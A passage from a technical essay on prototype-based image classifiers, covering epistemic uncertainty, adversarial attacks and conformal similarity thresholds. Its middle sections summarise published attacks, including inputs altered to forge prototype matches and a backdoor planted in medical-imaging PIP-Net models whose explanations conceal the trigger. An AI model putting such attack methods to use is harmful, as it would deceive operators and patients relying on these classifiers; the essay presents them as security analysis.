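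Most formal work instead defines epistemic uncertainty about an input as the extent to which the many models that fit the training data about equally well disagree about its label. Distance isn't part of this definition. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) complain in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers have used the same name for quantities based on data density, information and variance, which can lead to different conclusions about the same input.

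### Measuring disagreement in bits

The usual way to put a number on disagreement is through the entropy of the predicted probabilities. With two classes, a certain prediction has an entropy of 0 bits and a 50:50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. If several models fit the data, then

entropy of their average prediction = average of their entropies + disagreement.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew which model was right. The second term is the epistemic part, called mutual information because it equals the information we expect to gain about which model is right by seeing the input's label.

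Suppose two prototype models fit the training data equally well. The first has its prototypes for A and B at (0, 0.2) and (2, −0.2), and the second has them at (0, −0.2) and (2, 0.2). The table shows the results of applying both models to the four inputs from the opening example, with uncertainties in bits.

| Input | Best similarity | Probability of A, model 1 | Probability of A, model 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
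|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0) | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (−6, 0) | 0.000000015 | above 0.999999 | above 0.999999 | about 0 | about 0 | 0 |
| (1, 5) | 0.000006 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Distance and disagreement lead to the same conclusion about three of the four inputs. The small difference between the models tilts the boundary between the classes, which has a large effect at (1, 5), so far from the data. The exception is the input at (−6, 0), which has the lowest similarity of the four but no epistemic uncertainty, because both models predict class A with certainty.

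Someone who trusts distance can reply that two models are too few. A third model might fit the same data but place a boundary at −4 and assign inputs beyond it to B. With enough such models in the set, the candidates would disagree at (−6, 0) too. So whether disagreement increases with distance depends on which models we include.

### Where distance and disagreement coincide

A Gaussian process, the kind of model SNGP uses as its last layer, assigns probabilities to infinitely many candidate functions, each of which predicts a number instead of a class. Its kernel specifies how closely a function's values at two inputs tend to agree. The variance at an input measures how much the functions that fit the data still differ there.

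A common kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two inputs. The similarity score in the prototype example uses the same formula. Before training, the variance is 1 everywhere. After one noise-free training point, the variance at distance d from that point is 1 − exp(−d²), which is one minus the square of the similarity. The variance is 0 at distance 0, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.9999 at distance 3. In this model, epistemic uncertainty rises as similarity falls.

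D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, extend the point to larger training sets. With this kernel, the variance is a constant minus a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training points. They loosely describe the variance as a constant minus the density of the training data.

They also show that uncertainty can easily fail to increase with distance from the training data. If only two functions are possible and they differ everywhere, a little data from one small region reveals which is right, and the uncertainty disappears at every distance. Ordinary neural networks fall somewhere between this case and the Gaussian process above. D'Angelo and Henning studied very wide networks with the standard ReLU activation, for which they could calculate the exact uncertainty, and found that the corresponding kernel didn't behave like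 a function of distance. When they trained such a model to tell two handwritten digits apart, one test digit had much higher uncertainty than one picture of clothing.

In another of their experiments, the true function was periodic. A model with a periodic kernel stayed confident far from the training data, whereas one with the distance-based kernel did not. The periodic model also predicted held-out points better, with a mean squared error of 0.014 against 0.029, though both figures have wide error bars. Its confidence far from the data would be a fault in a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but it is reasonable if the function is periodic. For example, we can predict next year's tides well even though next year is far from every recorded date.

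A distance threshold therefore rests on the assumption that what a model learns in one part of the feature space gives little information about the rest. This is often plausible for photographs of unknown animals, but less so when the classes stay the same and only the lighting changes.

### Unlimited data

Li and colleagues argue against using epistemic uncertainty as an OOD signal. They point out that with unlimited in-distribution data, only one setting of a model's parameters remains plausible, so there is no disagreement between plausible settings on any input, including unfamiliar ones. They conclude that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not measure whether an input is OOD.

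In a model with a single weight, the prediction is the weight times the input x. If the training inputs have a typical size of 1 and the label noise has a variance of 1, the variance of the prediction after n training examples is about x²/n. For an input of 100, far outside the training data, the variance is about 100 after 100 examples and 0.01 after a million. Uncertainty therefore grows with distance from the training data when the training set is fixed, but it shrinks toward zero at any given distance as more examples are added.

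Li and colleagues illustrated the effect by freezing the encoder of a network trained on ImageNet and training a new last layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. They represented the plausible weights of that layer with a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centered on the best weights. As they added training data, the Gaussian narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a network with a single set of weights. The experiment supports their argument for models of this type. But it allowed for uncertainty only in one linear layer, where theory already predicts the collapse, so it provides little evidence about uncertainty over what the encoder should have learned.

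Distance to a prototype doesn't shrink in this way as the training set grows. A million more photographs of dogs and trucks don't move a cat's features onto a prototype unless the encoder changes. This is an advantage for a detector, but it also means that distance can't measure the epistemic uncertainty of a model with a fixed number of parameters, at least once the training set is large.

Whether Gaussian processes avoid the problem depends on the kernel, even though each training point mainly affects predictions nearby. *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions* (Vazquez and Bect, 2009) proves that with the kernel exp(−d²/2), if noise-free training points densely fill any region, the variance goes to zero everywhere, however far from that region. With rougher kernels, such as exp(−d) or those of the Matérn family, the variance goes to zero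 only at places that the training points approach.

The smooth kernel fails because it admits only extremely smooth functions, and the exact shape of such a function in one small region fixes its values everywhere else. In one dimension, if we know the function's value and first m derivatives at one point, the remaining variance at distance d is the probability that a Poisson random count with mean d² exceeds m. With m = 0, this gives the 1 − exp(−d²) from before. At a distance of 3, knowing 20 derivatives reduces the variance from 0.9999 to about 0.0004, and 21 points packed closely enough together supply nearly the same information. With the kernel exp(−d), the variance at an input beyond the edge of the data depends only on the outermost training point. At a distance of 3 from that point, it stays at 1 − exp(−6), or 0.998, however many other training points there are.

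In practice the smooth kernel is much safer than this suggests, because estimating a twentieth derivative from noisy measurements takes a huge amount of data. Still, the theorem answers the objection only for some models. A Gaussian process with a rough kernel never loses its uncertainty about distant inputs, so Li and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to it. A popular alternative that behaves almost the same on small datasets lacks this protection.

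### More data or different data

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a simpler case of epistemic uncertainty that remains even with unlimited training data. There are two kinds of input. All the training examples are of the first kind, and their labels are random coin flips. Every input of the second kind has the same label, which is determined by a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The training data contain no information about the hidden bit, so after any number of training examples there is still 1 bit of uncertainty about the label of an input of the second kind. All of this uncertainty is epistemic under the entropy formula, because someone who knew the hidden bit would have no uncertainty about the label. A single labeled example of the second kind would remove it.

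The case is a problem for the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data can reduce. Young proves that this definition and the entropy formula can't both be right if "more data" means more from the same source. He divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source can remove and a part that only data from other sources can remove.

Developers' data is also far from unlimited. Young considers a version in which a few training examples do come from the second kind of input, and 10% of their labels are wrong. If one example in a million is of the second kind, his bound implies that at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains after 780,000 examples. This is expected, because a training set of that size would contain, on average, fewer than one example of the second kind.

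Low similarity fits the second part of Young's division fairly well. If a photograph is far from every prototype in a bird classifier, ten thousand more photographs of the species in the training set probably won't help, but a few labeled photographs of the new kind might. An operator who takes "epistemic" to mean that more data would help would therefore waste effort by collecting it from the original source.

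Epistemic uncertainty, the part that new data can remove, is hard to measure. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that how much uncertainty new data will remove depends on the loss from errors, the learning method and how the data is collected. Mutual information is only an estimate of that amount, and it can be a bad one. Suppose we know nothing about a coin, so every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The next toss has 1 bit of total uncertainty, and mutual information counts 0.28 bits of it as epistemic. Enough tosses will remove the whole bit if the coin always lands heads, but none of it if the coin is fair.

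### Pictures with several right answers

An ideal measure of epistemic uncertainty would be low for an ambiguous but familiar input. Confidence scores don't have this property. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from more than one class, and Li and colleagues used human annotations to find them. Classifiers were much less confident on these photographs than on other familiar ones, reasonably, since several answers are correct. But when Li and colleagues used confidence to separate them from the unfamiliar objects in ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

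The opposite mistake also occurs. Confidence was about the same for photographs of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as for familiar images. Across 14 networks, scores based on the class outputs had an average FPR95 of over 60%.

These results are evidence against treating all uncertainty about the label as a sign of unfamiliarity. They aren't direct evidence against using distance or disagreement, which researchers introduced partly to avoid this confusion. For a photograph of a dog with a ball, every plausible model may agree that "dog" and "ball" are about equally likely. The photograph may lie close to the dog prototype, but it may instead lie between the two prototypes, like the input at (1, 0). Its similarity is then lower even though the models agree.

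### Ignorance close to a prototype

Inferring low epistemic uncertainty from high similarity is even less reliable than inferring high uncertainty from low similarity. Suppose one species' prototype is the average of the features of 4 photographs, and another's is the average over 4,000. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1 within a species, the first prototype typically differs from its species' true mean by 0.5 in each feature, and the second by 0.016. An input that coincides with either prototype gets a similarity of 1, even though the classifier has far less evidence about the first species.

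Mislabeled examples cause a similar problem. If a third of the stored "sparrows" are really finches, better labels would improve the classifier's answers, yet a new photograph can still match the sparrow prototype closely. Contradictory labels don't change the Gaussian process's variance either, because its formula includes the positions of the training inputs and the assumed amount of noise, but not the labels. An ensemble of classifiers is more likely to respond to them, because its members may resolve the contradictions differently.

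A wrong choice of model is harder to detect by either route. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes approximation uncertainty, which is about which candidate model is best, from model uncertainty, which is about whether the candidates include a good one. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) relates approximation uncertainty to the gap between the trained predictor and the best candidate. It relates model uncertainty to the gap between the best candidate and the best possible predictor, which comes from the choice of candidates.

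For example, let class A have clusters at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and let class B have clusters at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). A classifier with one average per class puts both prototypes at (0, 0) and gives every input a probability of 0.5. More data only make the averages more precise, so disagreement among models of this type goes to zero. An input at the center of any cluster has a similarity of 0.37 to both prototypes. Two prototypes per class would solve the problem completely, but neither the disagreement nor the similarity shows this.

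Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that assuming the set of candidates is right means ignoring this risk. They add that the risk is smaller for deep networks and nearest-neighbor methods, because their sets of candidates are very large. But a new class brings the risk back, however large the network is. Every candidate model for cats and dogs has to label an airplane as one or the other, and if they all choose "dog", the epistemic uncertainty from the entropy formula is zero. Distance has an advantage here unless features collapse, because an input can be far from every prototype even when all the candidates give it the same wrong label.

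### Benchmarks of epistemic measures

Researchers often test measures of epistemic uncertainty by how well they detect OOD inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) compares three measures of disagreement between models. One is mutual information, and another, based on the Brier score, is the average squared difference between each model's probabilities and the mean. The third, based on zero-one loss, is above zero only when models prefer different classes. If two models give class A probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95, their mutual information is 0.14 bits but the zero-one measure is zero.

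The networks were trained on CIFAR-10. Sets of plausible models came from three methods: training an ensemble, switching off random parts of a network, and using a Laplace approximation. These AUROCs are for the ensemble.

| Unfamiliar images | Mutual information | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

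Mutual information came first in all nine combinations of method and dataset, with AUROCs from 0.829 to 0.872. But in active learning, where the model chooses which examples a person should label next, the zero-one measure improved accuracy fastest. Active learning is closer to the definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that data can reduce, so success at OOD detection is doubtful evidence that a measure captures epistemic uncertainty. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier cite Li and colleagues' critique and warn that the result may depend on the kind of shift.

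The study didn't test distance. Mukhoti and colleagues' density score had done better on the same pair of CIFAR datasets, but in a different network, so the two results don't show whether density works better than disagreement.

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) report a larger comparison on ImageNet in *probly*, which introduces a software package for measuring uncertainty. Using a ResNet-50, they found that ensembles clearly beat a single ordinary network at detecting textures and nature photographs, which they class as far-OOD. So did some methods based on credal sets, which represent uncertainty by a set of probability distributions. Evidential methods, which train one network to output its own uncertainty about its probabilities, were among the worst. One of these, PostNet, derives that uncertainty from the density of the training data in feature space. Its poor performance is a mild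 reason for caution about converting density into epistemic uncertainty, though the way PostNet is trained may be at fault.

The active-learning results cast doubt on the idea of a separate epistemic score. On two tabular datasets, choosing examples by total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing them by epistemic uncertainty, and most methods did no better than an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples. On CIFAR-10 the two kinds of score performed more similarly, and the prototype classifier DUQ came close to the ensembles while using a single network. Hofman, Damke and colleagues suggest that the problem may be poor estimates rather than the principle.

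Young gives a reason to suspect the estimates. He trained small networks on many simulated versions of his two-kinds example with noisy labels, with each value of the hidden bit used in half of the versions. The best prediction for such a network is 50:50, so all eight members of an ensemble learned to predict that. Their disagreement fell from 63% of the true epistemic uncertainty early in training to about 0.1% at the end, while the true value never changed. He also proved that in a linear model with more weights than training examples, the ensemble's variance depends on the size of the random starting weights, which the developer chooses. Real ensembles lie between these extremes. Their disagreement can be a useful warning without accurately measuring missing knowledge, and the same may be true of distance.

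### An experiment that could decide it

OOD benchmarks can't settle the matter, because they check whether an input came from another dataset and not whether more knowledge would improve the answer. Active learning comes closer, but it usually measures accuracy on a whole test set, which doesn't show whether the inputs with high scores were the ones that improved. A direct test would follow individual inputs:

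1. Use images that many people have labeled, such as the CIFAR-10H collection. The spread of their answers gives an estimate of the uncertainty that no amount of data can remove.
2. Create known gaps in the training set. Remove nearly all the white cats, for instance, keep only a few examples of another subtype, and mislabel some of a third.
3. Train an ensemble and record each test image's best similarity and the members' disagreement about it.
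4. Retrain once with extra data from the original source, and once with the same number of correctly labeled images from the gaps.
5. For each test image, measure how much closer the predicted probabilities come to the human answers.

If low similarity measures epistemic uncertainty, it should predict which images the model improves on after retraining, including images on which the ensemble members already agreed. Young's division suggests that it would do this mainly after the second kind of retraining. If disagreement is the better measure, it should predict improvement at all distances from the prototypes, particularly for mislabeled and rare subtypes close to a prototype. Images that are far from every prototype but already have the right probabilities would be evidence against using distance, because retraining can't improve their predictions.

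The experiment would need many training runs, because both scores depend on the encoder and disagreement also depends on the starting weights. Simulations could provide a check, because Young's statistical test can show that data from the original source reduce the true epistemic uncertainty when that uncertainty is computable. In his trials, the test detected a reduction in all ten runs where one occurred and gave no false alarms in the ten runs where none did.

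New classes need separate treatment because a classifier for cats and dogs needs a third label before it can learn from a labeled image of an airplane. Retraining therefore changes the set of candidate models as well as the data. Any improvement would then reflect what Hüllermeier and Waegeman call model uncertainty, which disagreement among the original candidates can't measure.

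## Whether an input can be altered to match a prototype

An adversary can search for an input whose features lie close to a prototype even though a person sees no resemblance, and needs to find only one. None of the tests described so far used unfamiliar inputs chosen to deceive the classifier. In the earlier experiment, the features of dogs fell among those of cats by accident.

Benchmark results are a poor guide to whether someone could alter an input to match a prototype. If one unfamiliar image in a million is close to a prototype, a test on 10,000 images will almost certainly include none of them. But someone who can calculate how each pixel affects the similarity score can work out which changes will raise it, without trying a million images.

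If an input can be altered to match a prototype, high similarity is not evidence that the prediction is reliable. Low similarity may still be a warning, because an input that matches no prototype gives the classifier no basis for its prediction, whether or not anyone has altered it.

### Altered digits with credible labels

Papernot and McDaniel hoped that low credibility would also expose adversarial inputs, which are usually ordinary images changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. If someone alters a 6 so that the network labels it 5, many of its neighbors in the earlier layers should still be 6s, so the label 5 should have low credibility. The attack they devised against their own method had little success.

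Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, designed a stronger attack. Their adversary knows the network's weights, the training examples, the calibration set and settings such as the number of neighbors. Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt the method for handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and limited either the change to any single pixel or the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. A distance of 2.2 corresponds to changing each of the 784 pixels by about 0.08.

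| Attack | Size of change | Accuracy | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% | 0.66 |
| Papernot and McDaniel's | at most 0.2 per pixel | 88.9% | 0.08 |
| Sitawarin and Wagner's | at most 0.2 per pixel | 17.4% | 0.10 |
| Sitawarin and Wagner's | average distance 2.2 | 0% | 0.05 |
| Sitawarin and Wagner's | average distance 3.4 | 0.6% | 0.38 |

In the attack rows, the last column covers only the images that ended up mislabeled. The second and third rows show that the method had looked robust mainly because the first attack was weak. The last two rows show that an adversary who accepts somewhat larger changes to the images can get wrong answers with much higher credibility.

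A credibility threshold of 0.1 would stop most of the altered digits, but 28% would pass when each pixel could change by up to 0.2, and 43% when the limit was 0.3. At 0.3 the attack fooled the classifier every time, so an operator would accept wrong answers for that 43%. Sitawarin and Wagner's attack was not designed to maximize credibility, so one that was could probably get more digits past the threshold.

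The same threshold lowered accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.2%, counting refusals as errors. The researchers consider this a large loss of accuracy for such an easy dataset, but it is within the false-alarm rate that conformal prediction allows at this threshold.

The encoder seems to be the weak point. When the researchers attacked a nearest-neighbor classifier that compares raw pixels, they had to alter the digits by an average distance of 6.6 to reduce its accuracy to 9.9%. That is three times the distance that reduced the accuracy of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors to zero, though the ratio is approximate because neither attack is sure to find the smallest change that works. Some of the altered digits also became ambiguous to a person, such as a 6 that lost part of the line closing its loop.

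### A bird's head on its stomach

Prototype classifiers that display their matches seem to offer a second defense, since a person could notice that the matched patches don't look alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that this works only if the model rates patches as similar exactly when a person does. They tested both directions of this condition on ProtoPNets trained to recognize 200 bird species.

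In the first test, they changed pixel values by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the full range, a change people can't see. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach better than it had matched the head. To measure how often this works, they took 200 correctly labeled photographs and tried to make each one's five best-matching prototypes match other places in the image. They succeeded with at least one prototype in 99.5% of the photographs on one network and 93.0% on another. Moving a match is probably easier than making a foreign object match, because the photograph already contained the part that the prototype represents.

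In the second test, which involved no adversary, they applied strong JPEG compression to the training images of half the species, leaving marks that people barely notice. They then showed the models uncompressed photographs of those species, and similarity to the best-matching prototype fell sharply in the examples they present. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 80–82% to 45–50%. Only the photographs of the compressed species, about half of the total, had changed, so accuracy on those must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

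The low similarity was a justified warning about the answer, although a person would call it a mistake because the two versions of each photograph look the same. The models relied on the compression marks, and without them most of their answers for these species were wrong.

The gap between the two kinds of similarity remains unresolved, according to *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on models that compare image parts with prototypes. In one example it reproduces, a model gave an ordinary bird photograph similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993, out of a maximum of 1, for prototypes that a person may not find similar at all. The survey lists attacks among the obstacles to safe use and reports that none of the 53 papers addressed these obstacles. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew,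 Rana and colleagues, 2024) concludes that prototype classifiers with deep encoders are at best partially interpretable, because nobody can tell why the encoder puts two images close together.

### Car headlights as prototypes for birds

An adversary may also be able to alter the model. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) assume the adversary has full access to the model and its training data. They first attacked ProtoViT, a relative of ProtoPNet that uses a vision transformer as its encoder. They took versions trained on the 200 bird species, replaced the stored prototypes with features from photographs of cars, and briefly retrained the models.

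Accuracy on birds fell from 87.2% to 85.7% with one encoder, from 86.1% to 83.6% with another, and from 84.5% to 77.8% with the smallest. The explanations for the models' correct answers now matched birds to parts of cars. One model identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

A prototype can therefore be useful for classification even if the picture that represents it is meaningless to a person. Swapping the prototypes would also undermine a similarity check. Each new prototype is the encoded form of part of a car photograph, so that photograph would match it perfectly, and a bird classifier that accepts any input with a close match would accept the car.

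The second target, PIP-Net, has no stored vectors to swap. Baniecki and Biecek trained it to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. They then added a backdoor, a hidden response to a small mark in a corner of the image. The mark changed the prediction in 75% to 97% of cases, depending on the encoder, the images and the type of attack, while average accuracy on unmarked images fell by at most 6.4 percentage points. In many examples, the displayed prototypes didn't point to the mark. One version of the attack left the explanation almost unchanged, and another produced convincing but false evidence for the new answer.

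These PIP-Nets also failed to recognize unaltered images as unfamiliar. Their encoders were pre-trained on everyday photographs, but their prototypes and classes came from the medical images. They still accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained. Nauta and colleagues had reported acceptance rates of at most 12.9% between pets, birds and cars. The new result shows that those earlier results don't carry over to every use, but it doesn't refute them, because the medical models had different training images and only two classes.

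Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype explanations give no stronger guarantee of correctness than an ordinary network, and that they can create a false sense of security. Their attacks require control over the model or its training, so they matter most to people who use models trained by others. An operator who trained the model on trusted data still faces the risk of altered inputs.

### Training on altered inputs

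Adversarial training, the most common defense, adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data. When Hoffmann and colleagues tried it, the share of photographs in which they could move a prototype fell from 99.5% to 34.0% on one network and from 93.0% to 27.0% on the other. But accuracy on unaltered photographs also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% on the first network and from 79.6% to 58.8% on the second.

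Adversarial training doesn't always worsen performance on unaltered inputs. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) applied a newer form of it to AudioProtoPNet, which identifies birds from recordings. The model's average precision on seven sets of unaltered field recordings rose from 0.38 to 0.42. The training recordings were much cleaner than the field recordings, so learning to ignore small changes probably helped with both noise and attacks.

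The table shows how well the model maintained its performance under attack, from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (no loss). Attack strength is the largest change allowed at any point of the standardized sound image.

| Aim of the attack | Strength | Usual training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a randomly chosen prototype | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Move the features away from their original position | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
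| Cause classification errors directly | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Cause classification errors directly | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Adversarial training helped most against attacks on the features. It gave little protection against a direct attack on the predictions at a tenth of the strength, and none at half the strength.

A separate measure of how far the features had moved towards the chosen prototype suggested that close matches were hard to produce, even when the model was trained in the usual way. This is mildly encouraging for a similarity threshold. But an adversary who only wants a wrong answer accepted can aim for whichever wrong prototype is easiest to reach. Heinrich and colleagues also didn't test whether a threshold would have caught the altered recordings.

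*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) defends against altered images by training the encoder to place them near prototypes computed from unaltered ones. It reports better accuracy under attack than competing defenses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with gains of 2.7% and 1.07% on two types of change that the training didn't include. The method aims to classify altered images correctly, so it reduces the need to abstain but doesn't make low similarity a better sign that a prediction is unreliable.

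### Checking several layers

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors already checks several layers, and an example from Sitawarin and Wagner shows where this helps. They altered an image of a 6 so that the method labeled it 5. In the first layer, its nearest neighbors were still mostly 6s, but in the last layer nearly all of them were 5s. A detector that uses only the final features, as most prototype classifiers do, would have treated the image as a normal 5.

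The first layer's neighbors alone can't outnumber those in the other layers. With 75 neighbors in each of four layers, suppose the first layer's neighbors are all 6s and the rest are all 5s. Then 75 neighbors have a label other than 5 and 225 have a label other than 6, so the method predicts 5. The prediction's credibility is the share of genuine digits that have at least 75 neighbors whose labels differ from their own. If 10% do, the credibility is 0.10, which is the average in the table for changes of at most 0.2 per pixel.

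A developer could give the first layer more weight or reject any input whose layers disagree. Either change might stop this attack, but an adversary who knows the new rule can include the first layer in the search. The earlier defense also seemed strong until someone designed an attack specifically for it.

### Proving that a match is out of reach

A proof can cover every attack within a given limit. For a classifier that compares raw inputs with prototypes, the proof is simple, because moving an input by a distance r changes its distance to any prototype by at most r. If the nearest prototype of the predicted class is 3 units away and the nearest prototype of another class is 7 units away, no change smaller than 2 units can alter the prediction. The same reasoning applies to a similarity threshold. If the classifier accepts only inputs within 4 units of a prototype, and an input is 10 units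 from the nearest one, an adversary has to move it at least 6 units to get it accepted.

In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) developed efficient ways to calculate such limits, including for a perceptual distance meant to reflect how different two images look to people. With that distance, their classifier labeled 80.3% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and for 40.5% they could prove that no change within a chosen distance would produce an error. But the perceptual distance is calculated from a neural network's features, so the proof is meaningful only to the extent that those features capture what looks similar to people.

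If an encoder is trained without restrictions, the distance between two inputs can't be inferred from the distance between their features. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, prove a bound that relates the two. If no change smaller than ε in the features can alter the prediction, and the encoder stretches distances near the input by at most a factor of L, then no change smaller than ε/L in the input can alter it. In the threshold example, the features have to move 6 units, so with L = 2 the input has to move at least 3. With L = 1,000, a move of 0.006 might be enough.

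Khan and colleagues' training method adds random noise to each image and penalizes the encoder if the features move too far. On handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, a prototype classifier with this encoder kept 52.9% accuracy, while every model with an unrestricted encoder failed almost completely. But random noise covers only some of the possible changes, and an adversary may find one that the training missed. Khan and colleagues therefore describe the robustness as empirical, not certified.

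Even a valid certificate covers only small changes to a given input. An adversary who can submit any input, even one that looks like noise, may start from an image whose features already lie near a prototype. Ruling this out would also require a limit on how much the encoder shrinks distances between inputs, and no encoder that reduces the number of dimensions can meet such a limit for all inputs.

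### Forged matches and forced refusals

It is unsafe to accept an answer because the input closely matches a prototype if an adversary may have chosen the input. In ordinary use, most inputs close to a prototype may well be familiar, but we can't infer that an input is familiar if someone chose it because it is close.

Rejecting a prediction when the input matches no prototype is still reasonable, because an adversary then has to fool the similarity check as well as the classifier. This rules out some attacks and may require larger changes to the input. The threshold of 0.1 stopped 72% of the altered digits when each pixel could change by at most 0.2. That figure isn't a lower limit on future protection, because the attack wasn't designed to pass the threshold.

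Some adversaries may try to make the classifier refuse by altering familiar inputs until they no longer resemble any prototype. This could overwhelm the reviewers of withheld cases or stop a system from recognizing something it should. The refusals would still be justified, because the altered inputs are far from every prototype in feature space, but they would no longer indicate a new kind of object.

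## Whether a similarity threshold is usable in practice, with evidence from medical imaging

A classifier needs a threshold to refuse inputs that have low similarity to every prototype. The developer has to choose it without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. Someone has to deal with every refused input, so the number of refusals matters as much as the AUROC.

### One threshold or one per class

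The usual way to set a threshold requires only familiar data. The developer holds back, say, 1,000 examples from training, measures each one's distance to the nearest prototype and sets the threshold so that 95% of them pass. Using training examples instead would make the threshold too strict, because training has pulled them towards the prototypes.

A single distance threshold for all classes can reject a much larger share of one class than of another. Suppose 800 of 1,000 held-out examples belong to a compact class, whose distances to its prototype average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 200 belong to a varied class, whose distances average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. If the distances are roughly Gaussian, a threshold of about 5.7 rejects 50 examples, which make up a quarter of the varied class and include practically none of the compact one. The same threshold accepts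 an unfamiliar input 4 units from the compact class's prototype, although almost no member of that class is that far away.

Separate thresholds of about 2.8 and 6.6 would reject 5% of each class. A developer should set each threshold using the held-out examples that the classifier assigns to that class, because a new input's true class is unknown. The developer can also give a varied class several prototypes, as Le and colleagues recommend, so that its less typical members are similar to at least one prototype.

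### What a conformal test promises

A conformal outlier test offers the same guarantee as a credibility threshold. If it rejects inputs with a p-value of 5% or less, it rejects at most 5% of familiar inputs on average, but there is no limit on how many unfamiliar inputs it accepts. The guarantee requires the new inputs and the held-out examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

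The guarantee holds only on average across sets of held-out examples, so a developer with one set may get a false-alarm rate above the target. According to *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021), with n held-out examples and a target rate of α, the true rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 100 examples and a target of 10%, there is about a 5.5% chance that the true rate is above 15%. With 1,600 examples and the same target, the true rate is very unlikely to exceed even 12%. Low targets need more data. With 1,600 examples and a target of 1%, there is still about a 3% chance that the true rate is above 1.5%.

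Rare classes are a problem for separate thresholds. With n held-out examples of a class, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so with fewer than 19 examples the p-value is always above 5%. A test at the 5% level then accepts everything the classifier assigns to that class.

Bates and colleagues also show how to adjust the p-values so that the limit on false alarms holds for a chosen share of developers, such as 90%. With 1,000 held-out examples, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the test catches fewer unfamiliar inputs.

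A hospital might also want to know whether a month's scans include any unfamiliar ones. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine many p-values into one test, raises too many false alarms here because all the p-values depend on the same held-out examples. If there are three times as many new scans as held-out ones, and both numbers are large, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate actually has a rate of 20.5%. Bates and colleagues provide a correction.

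No adjustment of this kind helps if the inputs stop being exchangeable. If distances for familiar scans are Gaussian and a new scanner increases all of them by one standard deviation, a threshold that rejected 5% of familiar scans will now reject 26%.

### When most alarms are false

A threshold that works as intended can still produce mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. PIP-Net, trained on pets and tested with birds as the unfamiliar inputs, accepted 95% of familiar inputs and 12.9% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of 10,000 inputs were unfamiliar, a detector with those rates would reject 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs and 87 of the 100 unfamiliar ones. Only 15% of those 582 rejections would be correct, and the other 13 unfamiliar inputs would be accepted.

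The result depends heavily on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

| Unfamiliar share of 10,000 inputs | Alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Unfamiliar inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,321 | 66% | 129 |
| 1% | 582 | 15% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 508 | 1.7% | 1 |

A detector can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. With the earlier losses of 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for a rejection, the 582 rejections in the middle row add a loss of 582 but prevent a loss of about 870, assuming the answers for familiar inputs are right. In the last row, 508 rejections prevent a loss of only 87. A reviewer who finds that 98 alarms in 100 are false may also stop taking them seriously.

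An operator can instead limit the share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for this, still works with conformal p-values, on average over held-out sets and batches of inputs:

1. Sort the p-values of a batch of m inputs from smallest to largest.
2. Choose q, the largest acceptable share of false alarms. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m.
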